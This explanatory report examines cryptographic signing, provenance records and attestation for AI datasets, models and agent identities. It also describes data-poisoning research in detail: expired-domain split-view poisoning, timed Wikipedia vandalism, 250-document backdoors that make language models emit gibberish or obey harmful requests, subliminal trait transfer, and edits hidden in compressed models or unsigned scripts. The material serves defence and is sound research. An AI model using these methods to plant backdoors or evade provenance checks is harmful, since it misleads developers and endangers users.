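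Signed revisions help trace tampering by insiders. If somebody changes 200 labels between versions 1.2 and 1.3 of Office Faces, the signature on that revision shows whose key was used to approve the change, which a single company signature on version 1.3 would not show.

The agencies say the database helps ensure that no single party can alter data undetected, but that depends on who keeps copies. A company that runs its own database and holds the signing key could rewrite an old entry and sign the result again, and nobody would notice unless an outsider had kept an earlier root.

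Certification covers only *known* compromised data, so a supplier that has never looked for poisoned records can sign it honestly. The agencies would like suppliers to describe how they filter their data and provide test results, but consider it impractical for now to prescribe exact filtering methods.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published its guidance on the AI supply chain in October 2025, and NSA and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom joined a revision in March 2026. The guidance states that hashes and signatures verify data only against its source and do not reveal changes made before publication. It adds that methods for showing every change since a dataset's creation are still in development. The May 2025 guidance had recommended tracking provenance as a practical step without this caveat.

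The same guidance tells organisations to require a bill of materials for AI systems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a summary of the March revision, lists a new section on quarantine and testing. An organisation should hold outside data on an isolated system and scan it for malicious content and poisoning before moving it to internal systems. A dataset with a valid signature still needs these checks, so the team would verify the manifest for the face photographs and then test the pictures.

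Other frameworks combine signatures with judgements about reputation. *Data Provenance*, part of a security guide from the American research institute RAND, lists hashes, signatures, certificates and bills of materials. It also describes scoring sources by signals such as how often others cite them and which institution they come from. These scores are meant to estimate whether a source is believable, which a signature doesn't establish, but a respected institution can also publish bad data.

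### Practical costs

**Streaming data.** Some datasets are too large to download before training, so the program receives them in chunks. VAMP supports this with an ordered list of chunk hashes, and the program checks each chunk against the list as it arrives. But neural networks usually learn from small groups of records called minibatches, and developers often choose the minibatch size by trial and error. Stokes and colleagues note that checking data one minibatch at a time requires hashes for every size a developer might choose. A million records with sizes of 32, 64 and 128 would need 54,688 hashes. Signing a root over individual records avoids this problem, because the program can check each record regardless of its minibatch.

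**Augmentation.** Developers often enlarge an image dataset by flipping, cropping or resizing its pictures, and each new picture has a new hash. NSA and its partners advise storing every lasting change as a new entry, with a note of what changed. If a team saves one flipped and one cropped copy of each of 40,000 photographs, it adds 80,000 entries. Many training programs instead make random changes in memory and discard the results, which leaves no file to sign. The team can then sign the program and the starting value of its random number generator, so someone else can try to recreate the pictures.

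**Deletion.** A person in one of the photographs may have a legal right to have it erased, which an append-only record would prevent if it held the photographs themselves. The agencies recommend such a record only "where feasible", and accept that organisations may need to delete old material that is no longer relevant. A common solution is to keep the photographs elsewhere and put only their hashes in the record, which VAMP allows. In the example with eight records, the company could delete the photograph and label of record 6 but keep its hash, 40. The root would still be 25, and the team could still check the other seven records.

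Anyone with an exact copy of the photograph and its label could still use the remaining hash to confirm that the photograph was once in the dataset. If the record were a phone number, someone could recover it by hashing every possible number until one matched. The company can prevent both by adding a secret random value to each record before hashing it, and deleting that value along with the record. These steps don't remove what a model has already learned from the photograph.

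If a dataset only links to pictures on other people's websites, its curator can list each picture as an ingredient in a C2PA manifest, with its full address and hash. A collection data hash doesn't suit such datasets because it accepts only addresses relative to the manifest's location. NSA and its partners advise curators to download the pictures again periodically to check for changes.

Users who discard every picture with a changed hash will lose good pictures as well as swapped ones. If a website compresses its photographs to save space, every hash changes even though the pictures look the same as before. The curator can sign an updated list, but must first download and inspect the pictures again.

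Raw web crawls are even harder to verify, because no curator has approved an original version that a user could compare with a later one. The agencies suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, since an attacker would then have to poison many sites. They recommend that organisations avoid web crawls until there are better ways to establish trust, unless they have the resources to check the data themselves. Few companies that build large language models are likely to wait, because they rely heavily on web crawls.

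## Whether signing stops data poisoning

The argument that signing protects a model from poisoned data has four premises. Suppose an attacker wants a face-recognition login to accept a stranger as an employee.

1. The attacker has to change the training data.
2. The attacker makes the change after the publisher signs the data.
3. The team checks every signature and hash, and trains only on data that passes.
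4. The data contained no other poison when the publisher signed it.

Premises 1 to 3 guarantee that the team notices the attacker's change. Premise 4 adds that the photographs it trains on are clean.

When all four hold, signing stops a reseller who swaps photographs, a thief who edits labels on a download server, and an employee without the signing key who alters the stored copy. Stokes and colleagues designed VAMP with such attackers in mind, including both insiders and outsiders who intercept data crossing a network.

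### Signing each picture with its label

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argued that most companies should rely on ordinary security measures instead of paying for models that resist attack. Against poisoning, they proposed signing each item of data together with its label. For a picture *x* with label *y*, the signature is

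*s* = Sign(private key, H(*x*, *y*))

An attacker who can write to the team's storage can no longer change a label from "visitor" to "employee", because the signature on that picture and its label would fail. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still poison the data at its source, but this is harder. The attacker could alter a picture before it reaches the people who label it, so that it gets a correct label and still misleads the model. Or the attacker could get a job as a labeller and mislabel enough pictures to matter without anyone noticing. If several people label each picture, the honest ones will usually outvote the attacker.

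Both routes affect only new data, which limits the damage. If the team discovers that poison arrived in June, it can go back to the May version, and the signatures show that nobody has altered that version since. If each labeller signs with a separate key, the team can also find every other label that the culprit signed.

Going back works only if the team knows roughly when the poison arrived and has a version from before then.

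If the pairs are signed one by one, an attacker could also delete most of the pictures of one employee, or copy a mislabelled picture a thousand times, and every pair left in the folder would still have a valid signature. If the company had once corrected a label, the attacker could put the old pair back, since its signature is still valid. A signed Merkle root over the current version of the folder would reveal all these changes.

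Raff and colleagues called poisoning by outsiders "unrealistic" for most companies. They calculated risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do, and put the probability close to zero. They had found no real case of poisoning by an attacker without detailed inside knowledge, and they thought anyone who needed to change a lot of data would find an easier way to do harm. Later experiments have undermined the assumption that poisoning takes a lot of data.

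### Pictures that change after the curator lists them

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because the curators can't afford to store the pictures or have no right to redistribute them. Whoever downloads such a dataset gets whatever the websites serve that day. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this by buying expired domain names and replacing the pictures there. The paper called this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the downloader see different pictures at the same address.

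At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 a year on expired domains and controlled at least 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in their own copy of that dataset and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also bought some of the expired domains and counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned, but their server returned an error message instead of a picture.

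A hash reveals the swap if the curator computed it when first viewing the picture. Only two of the ten datasets in the study, both collections of celebrity faces, came with hashes. Of the six most popular download scripts for each of the two datasets, only one checked the hashes, so the third premise failed for most users.

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, who then published image hashes for six of the datasets. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had recorded. But three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes.

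Rejecting pictures that fail a hash check can also discard most of a dataset. The Conceptual Captions dataset listed 3.3 million pictures in 2018. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a team that rejected every mismatch would keep a third of the dataset. Most of the 1.8 million changed pictures had probably just been resized or compressed. Carlini and colleagues searched the dataset for malicious swaps and found none. The closest case was a domain whose new owner showed an advertisement in place of every picture.

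Checking pictures with a perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep more of them. But an attacker can design a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original.

The timing of the hashing also matters. COYO-700M, another large list of pictures, took nearly a year to collect. On the day of its release, an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its pictures. If a curator waits until release to download the pictures again and hash them, some of the hashes may be of pictures an attacker has already swapped.

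### Poison that arrives before the signature

Anyone who can publish a web page or edit an encyclopedia can poison the data before a dataset's publisher signs it. This is the most serious objection to relying on signatures, because the attacker doesn't need to tamper with signed data.

Wikipedia is the best-studied example. Many developers train on its twice-monthly snapshots. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when the snapshot program copied it. In 2022 the program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article. Roughly 35% of corrections took longer than that. Without making any edits themselves, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the English articles if Wikipedia had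 no other defences, such as blocking accounts. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%.

The publisher's hash covers the bad edits too, so Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted volunteers correct it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%, so a snapshot signed after the longer delay would contain less of it. The delay doesn't help with subtle edits that no volunteer notices, and a general web crawl has no volunteers to review it.

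In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, but people now openly try to poison such datasets. Landymore's *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (2026) describes a project that asks website owners to hide links to faulty computer code where AI companies' crawlers will collect it. He notes that nobody knows how many owners will take part or how easily the companies can filter out the code. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that President Trump had died of rabies. This is weak evidence that they poisoned training data, because the summary may have repeated a web page that was never in the model's training data.

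Companies also face attacks on the smaller datasets they use to adapt a finished model. In *Trained to betray*, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands. A signature would expose a poisoned copy of a trusted company's model, but not a poisoned model that the attacker had published and signed under their own name.

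### How 250 documents can be enough

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a share of all training data. One earlier experiment assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which for a large language model is more text than most attackers could place. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attack's success depends on that share.

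Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Half of the models trained on an amount of text proportional to their size, up to 260 billion tokens, or word fragments. The rest, all from the two smaller sizes, trained on half or double that amount. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour (here, writing gibberish) that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase.

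The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

This makes it hard to protect a model by ensuring that almost all of its data comes from trusted sources. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the other documents were about as long, the largest model was trained on roughly 155 million documents. The table shows how many would remain unverified if the developer had verified trusted publishers' signatures on the rest.

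| Share of documents from trusted publishers | Documents left over | Compared with the 250 needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,550,000 | 6,200 times as many |
| 99.9% | 155,000 | 620 times as many |
| 99.99% | 15,500 | 62 times as many |
| 99.999% | 1,550 | 6 times as many |

If a developer reports that 99.9% of its data has a valid signature, the remaining 0.1% is therefore still more than enough for this attack. It would be more useful to count the documents that an outsider could have written, including those in signed collections, since a signed Wikipedia snapshot still consists of articles that anyone can edit.

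Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned trained models on smaller datasets. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. This casts doubt on the recommendation in the NSA's 2025 guidance to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data and the model "forgets" the poison.

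The experiments leave some doubt about the danger to commercial models. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and more complicated behaviours may need more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that usually follows. In a related test, further training on clean text alone slowly weakened a backdoor. The leading commercial models are also probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, although nothing in the results suggests that size protects them.

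### Signatures compared with statistical detection

The main alternative to signing is software that looks for signs of poisoning. Some detectors examine the data before or during training, and others examine the finished model. Stokes and colleagues preferred hashes because detectors rely on statistics, so they flag some clean data and miss some poisoned data.

A hash check detects changes to data almost without error, but as a test for poisoning it gives both false positives and false negatives. It flags the resized pictures in Conceptual Captions even though they aren't poisoned, and it misses a malicious Wikipedia edit included in a signed snapshot.

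Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a set of 155 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 1.55 million clean ones. Only about one in 6,900 flagged documents would be poisoned, so nobody could find the attacker by reading through them.

But the developer can delete everything the detector flags without reading it, losing 1% of its text. That leaves 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. The attacker could respond by placing 2,500 documents instead of 250, or by writing documents that the detector misses. Even so, an imperfect detector makes the attack harder, and the detector also works on unsigned data.

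Hash checks are more useful for the face photographs. The publisher supplies the files itself, so websites can't resize them, and a failed check is a good reason to stop. A detector might miss a few dozen changed labels among 40,000 pictures. The team has good reason to use both methods, and the NSA's guidance recommends both.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

An attacker also does not always have to change the data. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, and that text can carry unintended traits.

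Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment:

1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
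4. They train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student model sometimes answers that it loves cats, although it was trained only on lists of numbers. A reviewer who read every list would find nothing wrong. A publisher could sign the lists honestly, and the trait could still spread without anyone tampering with them later.

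Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues studied models trained with LoRA, a method that leaves the original model fixed and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest when the add-on was of medium size, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, a student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. When the opening instructions identified the model as ChatGPT instead of Qwen, the figure fell to 20%. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on behaviour.

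Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the effect can also occur when researchers train the whole model. They used small models and compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. When teacher and student started as copies of the same model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any control, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two belonged to different model families, only 14% did, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

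However, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between families. Qwen students learned none of three animal preferences from an OLMo teacher. Both findings could be correct if transfer between families is weak and appears only under some training settings. Either way, the risk is greatest when the teacher and the student come from the same original model, which is common when a company uses one of its models to train the next.

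Hadley and Gultepe (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that a standard audit of the training data would miss such a signal. They found traces of the teacher's trait in how the data would adjust a model during training, so a special test may eventually detect it. Until then, the best protection is to know which model produced the data. A reader can't reliably work that out from a list of numbers, so the publisher has to record it.

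A manifest for machine-written data should therefore give the exact version of the model that wrote the data and the model that version was built from. It should also include the instructions the model received, because in the cat experiment the trait came entirely from the instructions. A developer that later finds an unwanted trait in a model can then search its manifests for every dataset the model wrote. It can also avoid training a model on data from a closely related model whose behaviour it has not tested.

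Testing the teacher may not be enough. Tang and colleagues trained pairs of teachers with about equally strong preferences and found that one passed on its preference much more than the other, depending on how the teachers' training documents had expressed it. Ideally, the provenance record would also cover the teacher's training data. Nobody can supply such a record for text that unknown models have posted on the web.

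*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reports that poisoned data with little effect on its own can produce a hidden behaviour once a developer adds clean data. This makes it harder to rely on publishers' tests of their own data.

Two publishers could each test their data, find no problem and sign an accurate report, and the combined data could still be harmful. A developer therefore has to test both the mixture it uses and the resulting model. If a test finds a problem, manifests help the developer retrain without one dataset at a time to see which combination is responsible. For a large model, though, each retraining could cost millions of dollars.

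## Linking a trained model to its data

Suppose the team building the face-recognition login has the publisher's signed manifest for Office Faces and signs its own finished model. Both signatures would be valid even if the team had used other pictures or added 5,000 from social media, so a customer can't tell from them whether the model came from the Office Faces photographs.

Tests on a finished model can't reliably confirm or rule out that a particular record was in its training data, as Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. The developer therefore has to produce the evidence while training.

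That evidence is usually an attestation, a signed statement about how something was made or what a system did. A customer might believe it because they trust the developer, because a separate build platform or a secure chip made the record, or because it comes with a mathematical proof they can check.

### How developers sign models

Model signing as companies practise it today relies on the developer's word. The main format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. A model usually consists of several files: the weights (the numbers it has learned), configuration files, and a tokenizer that splits text into pieces.

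As with a dataset, the publisher signs one manifest that lists the hashes of all these files, and keeps the signature in a separate file. The user decides whether to trust the signer, then verifies the signature and checks the downloaded files against the manifest.

If each file is signed separately, an attacker could combine new weights with an old configuration file and every check would pass. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends a single signed manifest partly for this reason. It also advises users to verify a model just before loading it into memory, which leaves an attacker little time to swap the files after the check.

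A publisher can sign a model with an ordinary certificate or use Sigstore, an open-source signing system. *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how, with Sigstore, the training workflow proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log. There is therefore no long-lived key to steal, and a company can watch the log for models signed in its name.

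According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the OMS project, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting the format too. NVIDIA's software for running models compares checksums automatically, but users still have to check the signature in a separate step, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*.

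NVIDIA signs each model just before publishing it. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication, and suggests an attestation at both points. NVIDIA's announcement shows a "Signed" badge on Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. Users check the signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so a valid signature shows that NVIDIA published those files but not how Meta trained the model.

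### Claims about training data

An attestation can cover more than a model's files. The Coalition for Secure AI describes provenance claims, in which an identified signer states which process and inputs produced a model. The inputs could include the Merkle root of Office Faces. OMS does not yet have standard fields for this, but Maruseac and colleagues list training data sources among the planned additions.

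The team could sign a false list of inputs as easily as a true one, so the Coalition for Secure AI goes too far when it states that consumers "can believe the information contained in the attestation" if the signature is valid. The coalition suggests that customers trust a signer less after a false claim, but they first need another way to discover that the claim was false.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a longer chain of signed records. One record contains the Merkle root of the training data, and the next contains hashes of the model's weights and of the previous record. Further records cover compression, deployment and each answer the model gives. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has not adopted it as an internet standard.

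The links between records prevent a developer from quietly replacing the dataset record later. But a developer can put the hash of any dataset record into the model's record, even if the model wasn't trained on that data. The sample dataset record states that all the data is licensed and that screening for poisoned data flagged no documents. Only the issuer's signature supports these two statements, although Sharif lists false claims about training data as a threat.

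### Compressed copies

Many people run a quantized copy of a model instead of the original. Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely, often in about four bits. Someone other than the original developer usually makes the copy, and if that person signs it, the signature shows who made it but not that it came from the signed original.

A user could test this by compressing the original again and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded everything needed to repeat the compression exactly. This is partly because the file format, GGUF, has no field for details such as the compiler and processor, which can affect rounding.

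Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four of the repositories whose publishers had disclosed more. They could not reproduce any of the files in the most common four-bit format using only the published information. After they worked out a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part, they reproduced seven of eight target files exactly. Another compiler setting gave identical results on all the platforms they tested and barely affected quality, but it was still not the default as of September 2026.

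If a result can't be reproduced exactly, a user has to allow for small differences, and an attacker can hide changes among them. In one model with 1.1 billion four-bit weights, about two million small random edits could pass as ordinary variation. An attacker who chooses the edits carefully can change the model's behavior with far fewer. Liu and Tsai made tiny edits to the numbers for one word, and the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". An exact hash comparison would catch every such edit, but it would not detect a malicious original model that someone had compressed honestly.

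### Records made by the build platform

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for showing which source code a program came from, and Google (2023) proposed applying it to machine learning. SLSA's first build level requires a record of how the software was built. The second requires a hosted build service to generate and sign that record, and the third requires the service to be hardened against tampering.

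The main principle, as summarised by the code-signing company SignPath, is that the platform's own control system must write the record, not a customer's job running on the platform. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, an OWASP talk for software developers, suggests asking whether an attacker who completely takes over a job can still produce an attestation that others will trust. They can if the job has access to the signing key.

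This objection applies to Sigstore's recommended process for models, because the training workflow itself obtains the certificate and signs the model. An attacker who controls the workflow could have it sign a different model under the company's identity, and the log would then contain a valid signature for the wrong model.

For the face-recognition model, a stricter arrangement could work like this:

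1. The team gives the platform its training program and the Merkle root of Office Faces.
2. The platform fetches the photographs, checks them against the root and starts the program on an isolated machine.
3. When training ends, the platform hashes the model.
4. It signs a record containing the hashes of the program, the data and the model, with a key that the program can't reach.

The record could use in-toto, an open format for signed statements about how people make software. OMS already uses it for the list of model files, so developers can add more details without inventing a new format.

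This is better evidence than the team's own statement, but it shows only that the platform supplied the photographs. A program could ignore them and output a finished model that was already hidden in its code. A reviewer with access to the program could notice this, and could use the hash in the record to confirm that the same program ran. The customer also has to trust whoever runs the platform. If the developer owns the platform, its administrators may be able to change the record or use the key.

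### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the program as it loads and later signs a report containing that hash and any values the program supplies, such as the hashes of the dataset and the finished model. The customer checks the report with the chip manufacturer's certificate.

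In principle, the customer no longer has to trust the people who run the computer, but still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and know that nobody has extracted the chip's signing key. In 2018, researchers extracted such keys from Intel processors with an attack called Foreshadow. The risk is greater for training than for many other uses, because a dishonest developer may own the machine and have months to work on it. Someone also has to review the program, because the chip will sign an accurate report about it even if it secretly downloads extra data.

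The chip's guarantee also depends on how much of the training runs inside the protected area. In one test, Akgül and colleagues placed the program that selects the data and controls training inside it, which added 3–6% to the running time. The intermediate results of training stayed outside, so the guarantee covered the program and its settings but not all the arithmetic that produced the model.

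Draft standards in this area mostly cover finished models. The IETF's *AIR v1* (2026) describes a hardware-backed receipt for one request to one model and leaves longer chains to future versions. Sharif includes a hardware report in the deployment record but not in the records for data and weights.

### A proof for every training step

Akgül and colleagues propose using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A customer could check that a developer had followed a stated training procedure on a particular dataset without seeing the data or having to trust the developer or the hardware.

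The method covers fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further. It trains only a small LoRA add-on, so there are far fewer parameter updates to prove.

**Committing to the data.** Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the starting model and of the training rules, along with the Merkle root of the dataset. Each record's hash is

ℓ<sub>i</sub> = H(x<sub>i</sub> ‖ y<sub>i</sub> ‖ meta<sub>i</sub>)

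where x is the example, y is the desired answer, and meta gives the source, the licence and the hash of the code that prepared the data. If an outside registry records all three values, the developer can't change them later to suit the result.

The model learns from a small batch of records at each step. In public mode, the developer publishes the starting value of a random number generator, so anyone can work out which records belong in each batch. In private mode, the proof shows that every record belongs to the committed dataset without revealing which ones the developer used. Each proof took about 6% longer in private mode.

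**Proving the update.** In its simplest form, a training step is

θ<sub>t+1</sub> = θ<sub>t</sub> − η<sub>t</sub> g<sub>t</sub>

Here θ is the numbers being trained, η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and g is the gradient, which shows how changing each number would affect the model's error on the batch. (Akgül and colleagues use AdamW, a more elaborate update rule that also keeps running averages of the gradients.) The developer's software turns this arithmetic into equations and proves that the developer has a batch and intermediate values that satisfy them. The proof system works with whole numbers, so the software rounds decimals and approximates some functions, within error limits that the developer states in advance.

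**Joining the steps.** Each step also produces a new hash:

h<sub>t+1</sub> = H(h<sub>t</sub> ‖ H(Δ<sub>t</sub>) ‖ η<sub>t</sub> ‖ meta<sub>t</sub>)

where Δ is the change to the add-on and meta now describes the step. Since each hash depends on the one before, the developer can't drop or reorder steps unnoticed. The software then combines the proofs in pairs until one proof covers the whole run.

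Akgül and colleagues took the following measurements on 200,000 instruction-answer pairs, with texts of up to 2,048 tokens. The rank sets the size of the add-on. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove one step | 16.8 seconds | 31.2 seconds |
| Peak memory | 23.6 GB | 37.9 GB |
| Increase in perplexity | 2.2% | 2.9% |
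| Time to check the final proof | 0.18 seconds | 0.18 seconds |

The final proof was about 4 MB. At rank 8, doubling the text length raised the time per step to 40 seconds. When the researchers deliberately changed the learning rate during a run, the proof failed, as it should.

Proving 10,000 steps one after another, at 16.8 seconds each, would take about 47 hours, though several machines could share the work. The paper doesn't give the model's size, so it is hard to estimate how long proofs would take for other models. It also reports combining 10,000 steps per pass through the data, but 200,000 examples in batches of 64 make only about 3,100 steps. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that proving updates to all of a model's weights still takes a lot of computation.

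The method can also enforce limits, such as using no more than 5% medical records. The proof counts only records that the developer has tagged as medical, though. If the developer tags a patient's notes as "general", the count will be wrong but the proof will still be valid.

### Rerunning parts of training

An auditor can instead repeat some of the training, which takes less computation. Jia and colleagues proposed such a scheme, called proof-of-learning, in 2021, and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed one to verify training data in 2023. The developer saves copies of the model during training and records which data it trained on between copies. The auditor starts from one saved copy, trains it on the recorded data and checks whether the result is close to the next copy.

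| | Rerunning segments | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor sees | The data, the program and saved copies of the model | Hashes, settings and the proof |
| Extra work for the developer | Saving copies and records | Many seconds of computing per step |
| Work for the auditor | Repeating the chosen segments | Less than a second |
| What could escape notice | Changes in segments the auditor skips, or changes too small to distinguish from rounding | Changes within the stated error limits |

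The results may not match exactly because processors differ in how they round numbers, a problem that also affects compressed models. Akgül and colleagues add that a dishonest developer may be able to manipulate its records or choose which saved copies to show.

The chance of catching a change depends on how many segments it affects. Liu and Tsai give a formula for checking parts of a compressed file, and it applies here too. If *m* of *N* segments contain undeclared data and the auditor reruns *k* at random, the chance of picking at least one of them is

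P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 1,000 segments and 10 reruns, the auditor has a 65% chance if the developer used undeclared data in 100 segments, but only a 1% chance if it did so in one. Rerunning is therefore better at exposing a large undeclared dataset than a few hundred poisoned documents, which might fit into one segment.

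### Files that a signature leaves out

Even perfect evidence about a model's weights doesn't cover everything that affects its answers. Applications also use templates that prepare the user's question, scripts that edit the model's reply, and configuration files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) shows that an attacker can change what users see by altering these files without changing the weights.

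In their attack, a script and a configuration file each look harmless but together trigger a hidden change to the model's replies. The researchers used harmless changes, such as adding a banner or a disclaimer. They tested 15 models and reported detailed results on defences for five. The change appeared in 91–100% of cases without a defence, and in 75–82% when signatures covered the model but not the script and configuration file.

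The remedy is to sign the whole release. If the manifest includes the script and the configuration file, altering either one makes verification fail. Arif and colleagues argue that this blocks the attack "by construction". The OMS format can already cover these files, but the publisher has to include them. Often a different company writes the script when it builds an application around the model, so that company also needs to sign its own release.

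### The problem of undeclared data

Showing that a developer used certain data is easier than showing that it used nothing else. According to VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*, a complete list of inputs is only a "best effort" goal even at SLSA's highest build level. A platform can provide stronger assurance by cutting off the training program's internet access, but data may still be hidden in the program or in another file it loads.

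The zero-knowledge method comes closest to excluding other data, because its proof covers every update between the starting model and the release, but the proof doesn't show what data the starting model was trained on. A developer could train on stolen photographs first, name the result as its starting model, and produce a valid proof for the remaining steps. A customer can guard against this by requiring a starting model that someone else published earlier, but that model's training data may be unknown too.

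It is also difficult to prove that a developer did not use someone's photograph. A short Merkle proof can show that a photograph is in the declared dataset, but an ordinary Merkle tree has no equally short proof that one is absent. An auditor could compare the photograph's hash with all 40,000 hashes in Office Faces, but would have to look at the photographs themselves to find a cropped copy.

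## Signed identities for AI agents

A dataset's files stay the same after its publisher signs them, but an AI agent changes often. Its operator can run 20 copies of it, replace its model overnight and let a whole department use it. When agent A asks agent B for a refund, B can look up whose key A used, but it also needs to know whether that key identifies a particular copy, model or user.

It could stand for the company that operates A, for A's software, for one running copy of that software, for the model, or for the person A is acting for.

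| What the key identifies | The operator runs 20 copies | The operator switches to a new model | Alice and Bob share the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | All copies look the same | Nothing changes | B can't tell who asked |
| The software | All copies look the same | The identity changes only if it covers the model | B can't tell who asked |
| One running copy | Each copy has its own identity | The restarted copy gets a new identity | B can't tell who asked, unless each user has a separate copy |
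| The model | All copies look the same, and so do other companies' agents that use the model | The identity changes | B can't tell who asked |
| The person | All copies acting for Alice look the same | Nothing changes | B can tell Alice's requests from Bob's |

The best answer depends on what B's operator wants to do. To recover a wrongly paid refund, the operator needs to know the company. To block one hijacked copy without stopping the other 19, it needs to identify the running copy. If it tested A last month, it needs to know the software and the model to tell whether the results still apply.

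Existing standards often blur these distinctions. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports on IETF 127, the November 2026 meeting of the internet's main standards body. Participants discussed whether identifiers in OAuth, a common standard for giving programs limited access to accounts, refer to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. The difference matters more when an agent can create a subagent to do part of a task.

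Proposals also differ on how long an identity should last. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends a short-lived identity tied to the signature of the agent's current code and model, which other systems check at every critical operation. SpruceID, an identity company, wants a persistent identity that belongs to an organisation, with only the agent's permissions being short-lived. An operator can do both by giving the agent a permanent name and issuing short-lived credentials under it. Tying a credential to the model is harder for a company that rents its model from a provider, because it never receives the weights, so it can't hash them and has to rely on the provider's version name.

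In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked the public whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for one task, and whether it should be tied to hardware, software or an organisation. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

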